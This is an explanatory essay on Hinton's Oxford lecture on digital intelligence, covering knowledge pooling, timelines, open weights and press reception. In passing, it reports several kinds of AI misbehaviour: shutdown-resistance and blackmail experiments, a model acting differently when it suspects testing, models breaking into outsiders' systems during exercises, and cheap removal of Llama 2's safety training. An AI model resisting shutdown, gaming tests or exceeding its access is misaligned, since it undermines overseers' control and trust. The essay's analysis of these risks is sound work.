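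*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a method that was used to train a model with 12 billion weights across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 billion bits a second. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 billion bits a second, compared with 198 billion for conventional training. In real tests on Google's Gemma 4 models, average accuracy was 64.1 per cent, against 64.4 for conventional training. The leading models have far more than 12 billion weights, so these results don't prove that the method works for them. But they suggest that distance is a smaller obstacle to the pooling Hinton describes than it seemed in 2024. They are also good evidence that most of the bits exchanged in conventional training carry very little knowledge.

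### Most copies in use learn nothing lasting

A popular chatbot runs as many copies, which together hold millions of conversations a day. The copies mostly don't pool what they learn, though if they did, the chatbot would gain experience faster than any person could. Their weights stay fixed between updates, even when a copy uses what someone told it earlier or reads notes saved from a previous conversation. Copies that work as a team normally share their findings in text, much as people do. Companies can train a later model on saved conversations, but that is much slower than the continuous sharing Hinton's argument suggests.

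Smaller systems already pool what they learn from use. In 2017 Google began testing a phone keyboard whose word predictor learns on each owner's phone. The phones send changes to the weights back to Google, which averages them. In September 2025 the company behind the coding tool Cursor said it was retraining its edit-suggestion model several times a day, based on which suggestions programmers accepted.

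The main technical obstacle with large models is catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning can damage old knowledge. In 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a language model new facts and then retested it on general questions. Its score fell by 89 per cent when training changed all the weights, but by only 11 per cent when training changed a few memory entries closely related to the new facts. The same year, Adam Zweiger and colleagues had a model write its own study notes on a new passage and train on them. It could then answer 47 per cent of questions about the passage without having the text in its prompt, compared with 33.5 per cent when it trained on the passage alone. But it gradually forgot earlier passages as it learned later ones.

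In January 2026, Idan Shenfeld and colleagues used distillation with the same model as both teacher and pupil. The teacher had a worked example in its prompt, and the pupil learned to give the same responses without the example. Their model learned several skills one after another and kept the earlier ones. None of these experiments involved thousands of copies learning from the public at the same time.

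Companies also have reasons to be careful, because users could teach a shared model private information or deliberate falsehoods. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day, after users got it to post racist messages. Pooling spreads mistakes as efficiently as knowledge because an update reaches every copy at once, whereas a person with a false belief has to persuade others one at a time.

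### An even chance within 20 years

In his slides for the other talk, Hinton concludes that if energy is cheap, "digital computation is just better". At Oxford, according to *Latest Speech by the "Father of AI" Geoffrey Hinton*, he said that once energy is cheap, digital intelligence will surpass people because it shares knowledge better, and he put the chance of this happening within 20 years at 50 per cent.

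The sharing argument strongly supports the claim that digital models can come to know more than any person. Calling them "just better" is a stronger claim, since a brain still learns more from each example. The argument is also equally consistent with a timeline of 5 years or 50, so the 20-year estimate is Hinton's own judgement.

That judgement was close to the average view in his field. The survey of 2,778 AI researchers published a month before the lecture also asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined answers gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047, three years after the end of Hinton's 20-year period. A similar survey a year earlier gave 2060. In Hobart, Hinton said nearly all experts expect superintelligence within 20 years. A 50 per cent chance by 2047 doesn't support this, though some of the researchers may have changed their minds since.

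Some forecasters now expect it much sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They all think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The forecasting group Sentinel has moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, as Nextgov/FCW reported in *"I was seriously wrong"* (November 2026).

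If the risk were the same each year, Hinton's 50 per cent would imply about a 12 per cent chance by the end of 2027. The AI Futures Project's estimate is three to five times as high, but its forecasters have changed their dates sharply. Before this update, the forecaster who expected AI to replace the best researchers soonest gave only even odds of it happening before 2029.

Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. This mechanism differs from Hinton's, since an AI that designs better AI could speed up progress even if its copies never pooled what they learned from use. If superhuman AI does arrive by 2028, Hinton will have been right that it was coming but too cautious about when, and pooling may be only part of the reason it arrived.

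## What did the audience ask, and what did Hinton think could be done?

If Hinton took questions at Oxford, nobody seems to have published them. The University of Oxford, Cherwell, Lofthouse and Gardels all described the lecture without mentioning any questions from the audience. The recording ends with his 20-year forecast. The Vice-Chancellor, Irene Tracey, used some of the scheduled hour to introduce Hinton and present him with a certificate.

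The audience's questions are better documented for Toronto, where Hinton gave the longer version of the talk on 27 October 2023 and took questions for 52 minutes. According to the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*, people asked whether AI really understands, whether knowing more about its inner workings would help keep it in check, and whether it could have come up with the law of gravity. Shalev Lifshitz, an undergraduate doing AI research, debated the first question with Hinton. Lifshitz was still undecided afterwards because he thought the answer depended on the definition of "understanding".

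The philosopher Jennifer Nagel wondered whether the best AIs might take our side because they found us interesting. She pointed out that she could interest Hinton without being smarter than him if she knew something he didn't. This is a hopeful idea, but interest alone wouldn't keep us safe, since biologists find fruit flies fascinating and still breed them in bottles. An AI would also have to care what happened to people, which is what Hinton proposed two years later.

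### Why he thought climate change was easier

Lofthouse reports that Hinton finished the Oxford lecture by arguing that climate change is far easier to solve than AI. He also called for a huge increase in the number of researchers trying to guide AI and warned that "no one will turn it off". Lofthouse doesn't link these remarks to questions, so they probably all came in the lecture itself. But the order of his report is unreliable, since he puts the list of dangers in the wrong place.

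Hinton reasoned that everyone knows the remedy for climate change, which is to stop burning fossil fuels. He admitted that persuading people they had caused the problem had been much harder than expected. With AI, people could all accept the danger and still not know what to do about it.

The obvious equivalent is to stop developing AI. Hinton made this comparison in his question session with METR and said stopping might be the rational decision. But he saw no chance of it, because countries compete and AI has many good uses.

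His comparison is fair about knowledge but doubtful about politics. Fossil fuels supply about four-fifths of the world's energy and billions of people use them, while only a few companies can train a leading model, using chips from very few factories, so in that respect AI should be easier to stop. However, a country that halves its emissions does roughly half the good of ending them, whereas a ban on superintelligence might achieve nothing if even one developer in ten ignored it.

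Before the lecture, Hinton told the Financial Times that serious policy change would come only after a scientific consensus, as it had with climate change, and that there was none on AI. He quoted the physicist Max Planck's remark that science progresses "one funeral at a time". There was still no consensus in August 2026, when Hinton shared a stage in Las Vegas with the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng. The Current, an advertising-industry news site, reported that AI's pioneers could not even agree on what its biggest challenges were.

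### Is it racist to prefer people?

According to the Financial Times, Hinton used the lecture to reject an idea common in some West Coast technology circles, that it is "racist" to put our own species ahead of electronic intelligence. He joked, "We humans should make our best efforts to stay around."

The best-known example of the view comes from *Life 3.0* (2017), in which the physicist Max Tegmark recounts that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Elon Musk at a party of being "speciesist" for treating silicon-based life as inferior. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI by reward, argued in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for AI to succeed them and not resist it.

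The case is an analogy with racism, which is wrong because it treats people worse for a trait, such as skin colour, that has no bearing on how much their lives matter. Whether a mind runs on neurons or chips seems equally irrelevant. So if a machine can think and feel as much as a person can, putting the person first looks like the same mistake.

Hinton thinks some chatbots already have subjective experience, so he can't reply, as many people would, that machines feel nothing. In the Queen's University lecture that Stellar Moments summarises, he imagined a chatbot with a camera and a robot arm. Someone puts a prism in front of the lens, and the chatbot points to the wrong place. When it learns about the prism, it says it had the subjective experience that the object was where it had pointed. Hinton argues that it is using the phrase as people do, to describe what the world would be like if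 its senses were working properly. The example shows that a machine could use the words correctly, but not that it feels anything.

A better answer to Page and Sutton is that the analogy might show that cruelty to existing conscious machines is wrong, but it doesn't show that people must build their own replacements or make way for them. The belief that a more capable group may rightfully replace a less capable one also has a much worse history than the wish to survive.

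### More researchers, and what they would do

In the same interview, Hinton told the Financial Times that 30 per cent of AI researchers should work on safety, compared with about 1 per cent at the time. His estimate of the current share was roughly right, since Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated in 2024 that about 2 per cent of AI research was about safety. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and 22 others had made a similar demand the previous October, when they called on companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

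Safety research can also make AI more powerful. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues developed a way to train AI on people's judgements of its behaviour, partly in the hope of making it safer. OpenAI later used this method to turn a language model into ChatGPT, which set off the commercial race that worries Hinton. So the number of researchers matters less than what they work on. When University College Dublin gave him a medal, Hinton said more specifically that, while AI is still less intelligent than people, companies should have to run experiments on how it tries to escape control. The blackmail and shutdown experiments of 2025 were of this kind.

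Hinton also criticised the British government. The AI safety summit it hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023 had encouraged him, but he thought the government had since "basically decided that profits come before safety". This was only partly fair, because Britain had set up a state institute to test advanced models, and Cherwell mentions a new £80 million programme for nine AI research hubs, including one at Oxford. But the government was not requiring companies to do anything, and two weeks before the lecture it had repeated that it would not rush to pass a law on AI.

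### Should companies release their models openly?

Hinton also told the Financial Times that it was "completely crazy to open source these big models". A company that does this publishes the model's weights, as Meta did with Llama, so that anyone can download, run and retrain the model. He was concerned that this gives bad people enormous capabilities.

A company that keeps a model's weights private can refuse dangerous requests, watch for abuse and withdraw the model, but it loses these controls once it publishes the weights. In October 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues reported undoing the safety training of Llama 2's chat models for less than $200. Because a digital model is immortal in Hinton's sense, nobody can recall it once thousands of people have copies.

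LeCun, who worked for Meta at the time, saw a greater danger in letting a few companies control the systems through which most people will get their information. Open weights also let outsiders check what companies say about their models. Cooper and colleagues could measure how much of each book Llama had memorised because Meta had published the model's weights. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone.

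Supporters of open release add that the risk to consider is only the harm people couldn't already do with a search engine or an older model. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues found that existing research was insufficient to estimate this extra harm for most kinds of misuse.

This was a good argument for publishing the models of early 2024. It gets weaker as models become more capable, because reassuring experience with Llama 2 is a poor guide to a system that can carry out a cyberattack by itself, and a company can't undo a mistaken release. Testing each model before deciding whether to publish it would make more sense than banning or permitting them all.

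### From no solution to a mother

When the Financial Times asked whether anything could improve humanity's chances, Hinton replied, "I wish I knew." He said he was "just preaching the problem", not a particular solution. Cherwell reports that he favoured a pause in AI development until countries and companies had agreed on safety measures. But he had not signed the best-known call for a pause, made in March 2023, because he thought China would carry on if America stopped.

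Eighteen months after the lecture, Hinton proposed at a conference in Las Vegas that developers give AI "maternal instincts" (Rogelberg, 2025, *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He had earlier described a baby controlling its mother as a rare case of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one (Nobel Prize, *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*), and he now treated that relationship as a model for AI.

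The proposal replaced a hope Hinton had described in the METR session, that everyone would have a superintelligent assistant, much as a dim chief executive has an assistant who makes most of the key decisions. By January 2026, according to Stellar Moments, he considered this a fantasy of technology bosses who imagine they will stay in charge.

A caring AI might not leave people in charge either. A mother who cares about her toddler's welfare will take matches away without asking. A baby can get milk by crying, but it doesn't decide where the family lives. Maternal AI might therefore keep people safe and comfortable while making every important decision for them.

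Li, a longtime friend of Hinton's, made a similar objection at the same conference. She called his idea "the wrong way to frame it", ABC 17 News reported. She wanted "human-centered AI that preserves human dignity and agency", according to TMTPost's *'Godfather of AI' Warns Superintelligence May Wipe Out Humanity Without "Maternal Instincts"*. Her goal is more attractive, but it assumes that people can keep control of a superintelligence, and Hinton made his proposal because he doubts they can.

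Nobody knows how to give a network maternal instincts, and Hinton admitted that the technical details were unclear. A model that had only learned to look caring would get the same rewards in training. Hinton expects real care to last, because most mothers would refuse to have their maternal instinct removed, knowing that their baby might die. This is Bostrom's point that an agent has reason to protect its final goals. But it applies to bad goals too, so a model that had learned to keep people contented rather than look after their well-being would protect that goal just as firmly.

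Hinton also expects caring AIs to police dangerous ones, since people won't be able to. But at Oxford he argued that competition favours the most aggressive systems, so the caring ones would have to start with a large advantage. He seems to know how weak the plan is, since Stellar Moments quotes him as saying it "is not very good".

### A ban until it is safe

In October 2025 Hinton signed a short statement from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Bengio and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak also signed.

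In 2024 Hinton expected governments to do little until scientists agreed about the danger. Under the statement's proposed ban, companies would have to wait until scientists agreed that there was a safe way to proceed, so disagreement would delay the companies rather than regulation.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected that nobody could turn such a vague statement into policy. The statement doesn't specify how to recognise a superintelligence before it exists, or who would check. It is also unclear how scientists could agree that something is safe when nobody may build it. They could study weaker models, but people can still overpower those, which gives the models a reason to behave that a superintelligence would lack.

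### What he wanted in 2026

A year later, Hinton was also arguing for a more familiar kind of regulation. Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) describes an interview on 6 October 2026 in which he said that companies should have to prove a leading model safe before releasing it, as drug companies do for the US Food and Drug Administration. He had just attended a closed briefing for American senators and came away slightly more optimistic, though he noted that those who attended were the ones already concerned about AI. He thought there might be only one or two years left to prepare. He did not want all AI development to stop, because of its value in science, medicine and education.

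Drug approval is an imperfect template for this. A drug works the same way inside and outside a trial, but an AI model that suspects it is being tested, as Claude Mythos 5.2 often did, may behave differently elsewhere. A rule about release also doesn't cover what happens inside a company, and the Claude models that broke into outsiders' systems in 2026 did so during Anthropic's own exercises. Still, independent testers would find some dangers that a company had missed or preferred to ignore.

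Hinton's deadline deserves some caution, because he has been wrong about dates before. In 2016 he said hospitals should stop training radiologists, since AI would read scans better than they did within five years. He has since admitted the mistake. *'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 he had to defend his predictions against Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia. He also joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI.

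Such a body would need rival countries to cooperate. Hinton thinks they might, because no government wants AI to take over. According to Stellar Moments, he said the Chinese Communist Party and Donald Trump both want to stay in charge. He doesn't expect cooperation on cyberattacks or autonomous weapons, which countries use against each other. He has also suggested an international network of institutes that would study how to make AI benevolent and share their results without revealing their countries' best models. This would be easier to arrange than containment, because countries can share a safety method without letting foreign inspectors into their data centres.

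He sounded gloomier in November. TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off* quotes him saying that we might have been better off "never developing it". *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he and Christiano both warned at that month's Hinton Lectures that the time left to make AI safe was shrinking fast. *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that Hinton was pleased Anthropic was warning people about its own technology.

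An AI accident like Chernobyl might produce the political agreement that arguments have failed to produce. Within five months of the 1986 explosion, governments adopted a treaty requiring them to notify one another of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries, though they did not agree to stop building reactors.

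## How did commentators receive the lecture?

Most responses to the Romanes Lecture were news reports and summaries, and hardly anyone argued with it in print. The three reports written in Oxford mainly repeated Hinton's warning. Only Nathan Gardels's essay in Noema and a Chinese blog explained why he expected digital intelligence to win. Several writers made his conclusions sound more certain than his argument supported.

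### What the reports passed on

The table shows which of the lecture's main subjects each of five accounts covered. The last, *AI之父辛顿最新演讲* (*Latest Speech by the "Father of AI" Geoffrey Hinton*), is the Chinese post of 3 March 2024.

| Account | How networks learn | Why models understand | Why digital hardware is better | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Oxford | No | No | Only the word "immortal" | Yes |
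| Cherwell | No | Mentions the claim | No | Yes |
| Lofthouse | No | No | Only how much GPT-4 knows | Yes |
| Gardels | No | No | Explains it | Yes |
| *AI之父辛顿最新演讲* | Explains it | Explains it | Explains it | Left out |

In its report on the lecture, the University of Oxford gave slightly more space to Hinton's career and honours, including eleven awards, than to what he had said. It reported that digital intelligence is "immortal" without explaining that Hinton meant a model's weights can be copied to new hardware, so readers could easily have thought he was predicting machines that live for ever. It also said the lecture covered how to ensure digital intelligence "does not take control of humans", but Hinton described this in his abstract as the most urgent open question and told the Financial Times that he had no particular solution.

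Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, reported Hinton's promise to explain why AI "understands" but left out the explanation. It also credited his 2012 research on AlexNet with making large language models possible, although Hinton traced these models to his 1985 family-tree network. The claim was partly right, because AlexNet did win many researchers over to neural networks. Cherwell also named two Oxford institutes with an important role in dealing with the risks, one of which, the Future of Humanity Institute, closed two months later.

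The Financial Times column combined the lecture with an interview. It quoted Hinton's claim that AI models really do understand, and LeCun's view that the fear of an AI takeover is preposterous. None of the five accounts in the table included a living critic's reply to Hinton's claim about understanding.

### The other lecture about extinction

Lofthouse explained none of the technical argument to Oxford's alumni, but he made the most original comparison, between Hinton's lecture and one on empire and extinction that the historian Sadiah Qureshi had given across the road from the Sheldonian at four o'clock the same afternoon.

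Qureshi described how Europeans came to see extinction as a natural process. In the eighteenth century they saw the loss of the dodo as something people had done to nature. Then fossils suggested that catastrophes had wiped out species millions of years earlier. Once extinction seemed natural, it was easier to call the disappearance of indigenous peoples natural too, even where colonists were killing them. In 1871 Charles Darwin wrote that extinction came mainly from competition between tribes and races.

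Lofthouse says only that the ideas in the two lectures intersected, but Qureshi's history is a useful warning about how people discuss AI. Companies decide to build the machines and governments decide whether to let them, but calling the replacement of people by machines the next stage of evolution makes it seem that nobody is responsible. Hinton sometimes encourages this view, for example when he says that competing superintelligences would behave like chimpanzees. But he also called for many more researchers to work on guiding AI, which would be pointless if a law of nature determined the outcome.

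Qureshi also stressed that the United Nations defines genocide by intent, so a people can survive an attempt to destroy it and still be a victim of genocide. Hinton's worry about subgoals is almost the opposite case, in which a machine seeking more control for some harmless purpose could destroy people without aiming to.

### Two attempts at the technical argument

Gardels complained that people who understand AI rarely explain the existential threat in lay terms. He recommended the video as accessible to anyone "attentive and patient". He also explained clearly how mortal and immortal computation differ, including why a brain's knowledge dies with it while a digital model's knowledge can survive the loss of its hardware.

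Gardels's readers wouldn't have found out how the copies of a model share what they learn. His longest quotation appears to join the beginning of one sentence in Hinton's 2023 abstract to the end of another, and it omits the phrase that explains the sharing, "by averaging their weight changes". Gardels adds that the machines are acquiring "virtual omniscience", which goes well beyond Hinton's claim that chatbots can learn thousands of times more than one person. That would still leave a great deal they hadn't learned.

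Gardels also reversed Hinton's argument about subgoals. Hinton starts with a machine that has a task and seeks control as a subgoal. In Gardels's version, competition makes the most intelligent systems aggressive, and they seek control by trying to work out their subgoals. Eventually a superintelligence has "a mind of its own" and sets its own goals, which is closer to the familiar film plot in which a machine rebels. Hinton's argument is more worrying because the machine can end up resisting people while keeping the goal they gave it.

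The Chinese blogger covered far more of the lecture, from backpropagation to John Dean's memory, but left out the slides on risks "for various reasons", without specifying them. According to Lofthouse, Hinton's list of dangers included the kind of surveillance China already has, which might have been awkward for a Chinese writer to reproduce.

The blogger also made some technical mistakes. The post says biological intelligence is still better at recognising objects, apparently because the blogger confused brains with AI inspired by brains. It gives mixture-of-experts models as an example of systems that share knowledge instantly, but in those models different parts of one network handle different inputs. Hinton was talking about identical copies of a whole network, which can pool their learning whether or not the network is divided this way.

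Even so, the blogger engaged with Hinton's reasoning more than the reporters did, and changed position because of it. Before the lecture, the blogger thought it didn't matter whether language models have intelligence in the human sense, as long as they were useful tools. Afterwards, the blogger accepted that the question matters because the answer affects which research people pursue. The post also accidentally illustrates Hinton's point about false memories. The blogger used Google's Gemini Ultra 1.0 to summarise the video, which didn't mention when or where the lecture took place, so Gemini made up a time and a location.

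### How a possibility became a prediction

Hinton's abstract says that digital computation "may soon be much more intelligent than us", and that people probably couldn't stop a superintelligence *if* it ever wanted control. At Oxford he put the chance of digital intelligence surpassing people within 20 years at 50 per cent. The published accounts turned this into something firmer:

- The Financial Times took his answer to the title question to be "almost certainly, yes".
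- Gardels wrote that digital computation "will one day prevail".
- *AI之父辛顿最新演讲* announced in its title that digital intelligence will triumph, though the post itself gives the 50 per cent estimate.
- Cherwell reported that AI's ability to create subgoals would "inevitably" increase its power.

None of these is a wild misreading, but each drops a condition. Machines would replace people against their will within 20 years only if they surpassed people, then wanted control, and then got it. Suppose the chance that they would want control is one half, and the chance that nobody could stop them is 90 per cent. Using Hinton's 50 per cent for the first condition, the overall chance is

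0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.225

or a little over one in five. Even if they were certain to want control, it would be only 45 per cent. "Almost certainly" needs a much longer period and a view about what the machines will want.

Cherwell included Hinton's condition, introduced by "if", in the sentence just before the one containing "inevitably". A reader who remembers only "inevitably" will miss the part of the problem that researchers might be able to solve by influencing the machine's goals.

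Gardels's version of the conclusion is the hardest to reconcile with the rest of the lecture. He quotes Hinton as saying, "We were once smarter than animals; now machines are smarter than us." But Hinton also gave even odds of this happening by 2044, which would make no sense if it had already happened. He may have been talking loosely about how much GPT-4 knows. Lofthouse made a similar jump by treating the claim that GPT-4 knows thousands of times more than a person as, in effect, a "yes" to the title question. But a system can hold more facts than any person without replacing people, as an encyclopedia does.

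Hinton's spoken words, where available, are more careful than Gardels's account, which calls self-preservation an "imperative" and says an evolutionary culling "will take hold". Discussing competition between machines, Hinton said that if they get very smart and acquire any notion of self-preservation, "they may decide they're more important than us".

Hinton is partly to blame, because he asked in his title whether machines will replace people but gave a number for machines becoming more intelligent than people. Reporters who needed a short answer to the title question had to work out for themselves how greater intelligence would lead to replacement.

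### Few direct replies

No researcher or philosopher seems to have published a detailed reply to the Oxford lecture. Marcus attacked Hinton's view of understanding two weeks before it, but he was responding to a clip from Toronto. The lack of replies is only weak evidence that experts agreed, because Hinton had been giving versions of the talk for nine months and his opponents had already heard the argument. The lecture also contained no new experiment to examine and had no published text to quote.

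Later critics have mostly responded to Hinton's later talks. Cybernetic Forests' *Thoughts on Hinton* responds to his conversation with Fei-Fei Li in Toronto in October 2025. The writer, who spoke on a panel at the same conference, was frustrated that people there accepted that superintelligence was coming "based on Hinton's word alone" and debated whether maternal AI was the best protection against it without first asking whether it was coming.

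Much of the reply concerns machine experience, which neither summary of the Oxford slides mentions. Hinton thinks a chatbot misled by a prism would be right to say it had a subjective experience. The critic imagines a bicycle with automatic gears and a language model attached. When the bicycle fails to change gear on a hill, the rider presses a button and the language model produces an apology for having thought the ground was flat. The apology describes the mistake but gives no reason to think the bicycle experienced anything. This is a good answer to the prism example, but it doesn't address Hinton's Oxford argument that models understand, which relied on how features interact and what models can do, rather than on what they say about themselves.

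The critic also sees a contradiction in Hinton's warning about persuasion. If a chatbot's greatest danger is that people believe what it tells them, they should be more suspicious of what it tells them about its own mind. Cybernetic Forests adds that companies can already use chatbots to steer people, whether or not the programs want anything. Hinton would probably agree, since misuse by people was one of the two main risks he described. But the critic also states that language models don't think through answers and only put words in statistically likely places. That is hard to reconcile with the models' success on new mathematical problems.

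### How much did his reputation count?

The complaint about "Hinton's word alone" applies better to the Oxford coverage than to the lecture. Four of the five accounts in the table call him the father or godfather of AI. The University of Oxford listed his honours after its summary and gave no argument for the danger beyond a quotation. Gardels explicitly linked Hinton's concern to his knowledge, writing that he is "more in the know than most — and thus more concerned than most".

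Hinton's expertise doesn't prove that his warning about an AI takeover is right. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him for the same kind of work, isn't worried about one. Hinton's expertise is strong evidence about how networks learn, where his colleagues mostly agree with him and anyone can repeat the experiments. It is weaker evidence about what a superintelligence would want, because nobody has studied one and equally distinguished researchers disagree.

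Hinton's change of mind deserves somewhat more weight than his prizes, because he had spent his career trying to make these systems work and had no obvious interest in frightening people about them. Cherwell and Gardels both reported that he regretted part of his role in developing AI. But his change of mind, like his prizes, is a reason to take his argument seriously, and most of the coverage didn't explain the argument.

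Hinton's Nobel Prize later that year made it even harder to judge his claims apart from his reputation. Cybernetic Forests says he won it for backpropagation, but the Nobel committee honoured his work on Boltzmann machines, networks that learn by a different and more brain-like method, which engineers now use much less. Neither achievement makes him an authority on whether machines will seek power.

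### What became of the lecture

The video reached many more people than the Sheldonian could hold. The mirror-site listing *prof. geoffrey hinton* shows 238,000 plays about five months after its publication. Hinton's own page at the University of Toronto puts the Romanes Lecture first among his video lectures, ahead of longer versions from MIT (December 2023) and Cambridge (May 2023). These three appear newest first, and the page lists nothing later, so the order may not mean he considers the Romanes Lecture his best.

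Few later writers seem to cite the Oxford lecture specifically. Its title spread more widely because Hinton kept using it. Lifeboat's *Geoff Hinton — Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2025) reposted a talk of that name from Remarkable 2024, an event held by the Vector Institute in Toronto. Hinton used the title again at the University of Bristol in June 2025, with an abstract that began with the tiny language model of 1985 and its two theories of meaning. A citation that gives the title without a date or place could therefore refer to any of several talks with different contents.

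The argument about hardware also drew comment when Hinton made it under another title. *The Math of Immortality* (2026), by Jason vs the Noise, is a personal response to his lecture "Will AI Outsmart Human Intelligence". The writer came away thinking that AI is becoming "structurally immortal" because machines can share weights while people have to teach through language. Gardels had picked out the same point two years earlier. It is easy to overstate, since a company can delete its copies of a model.
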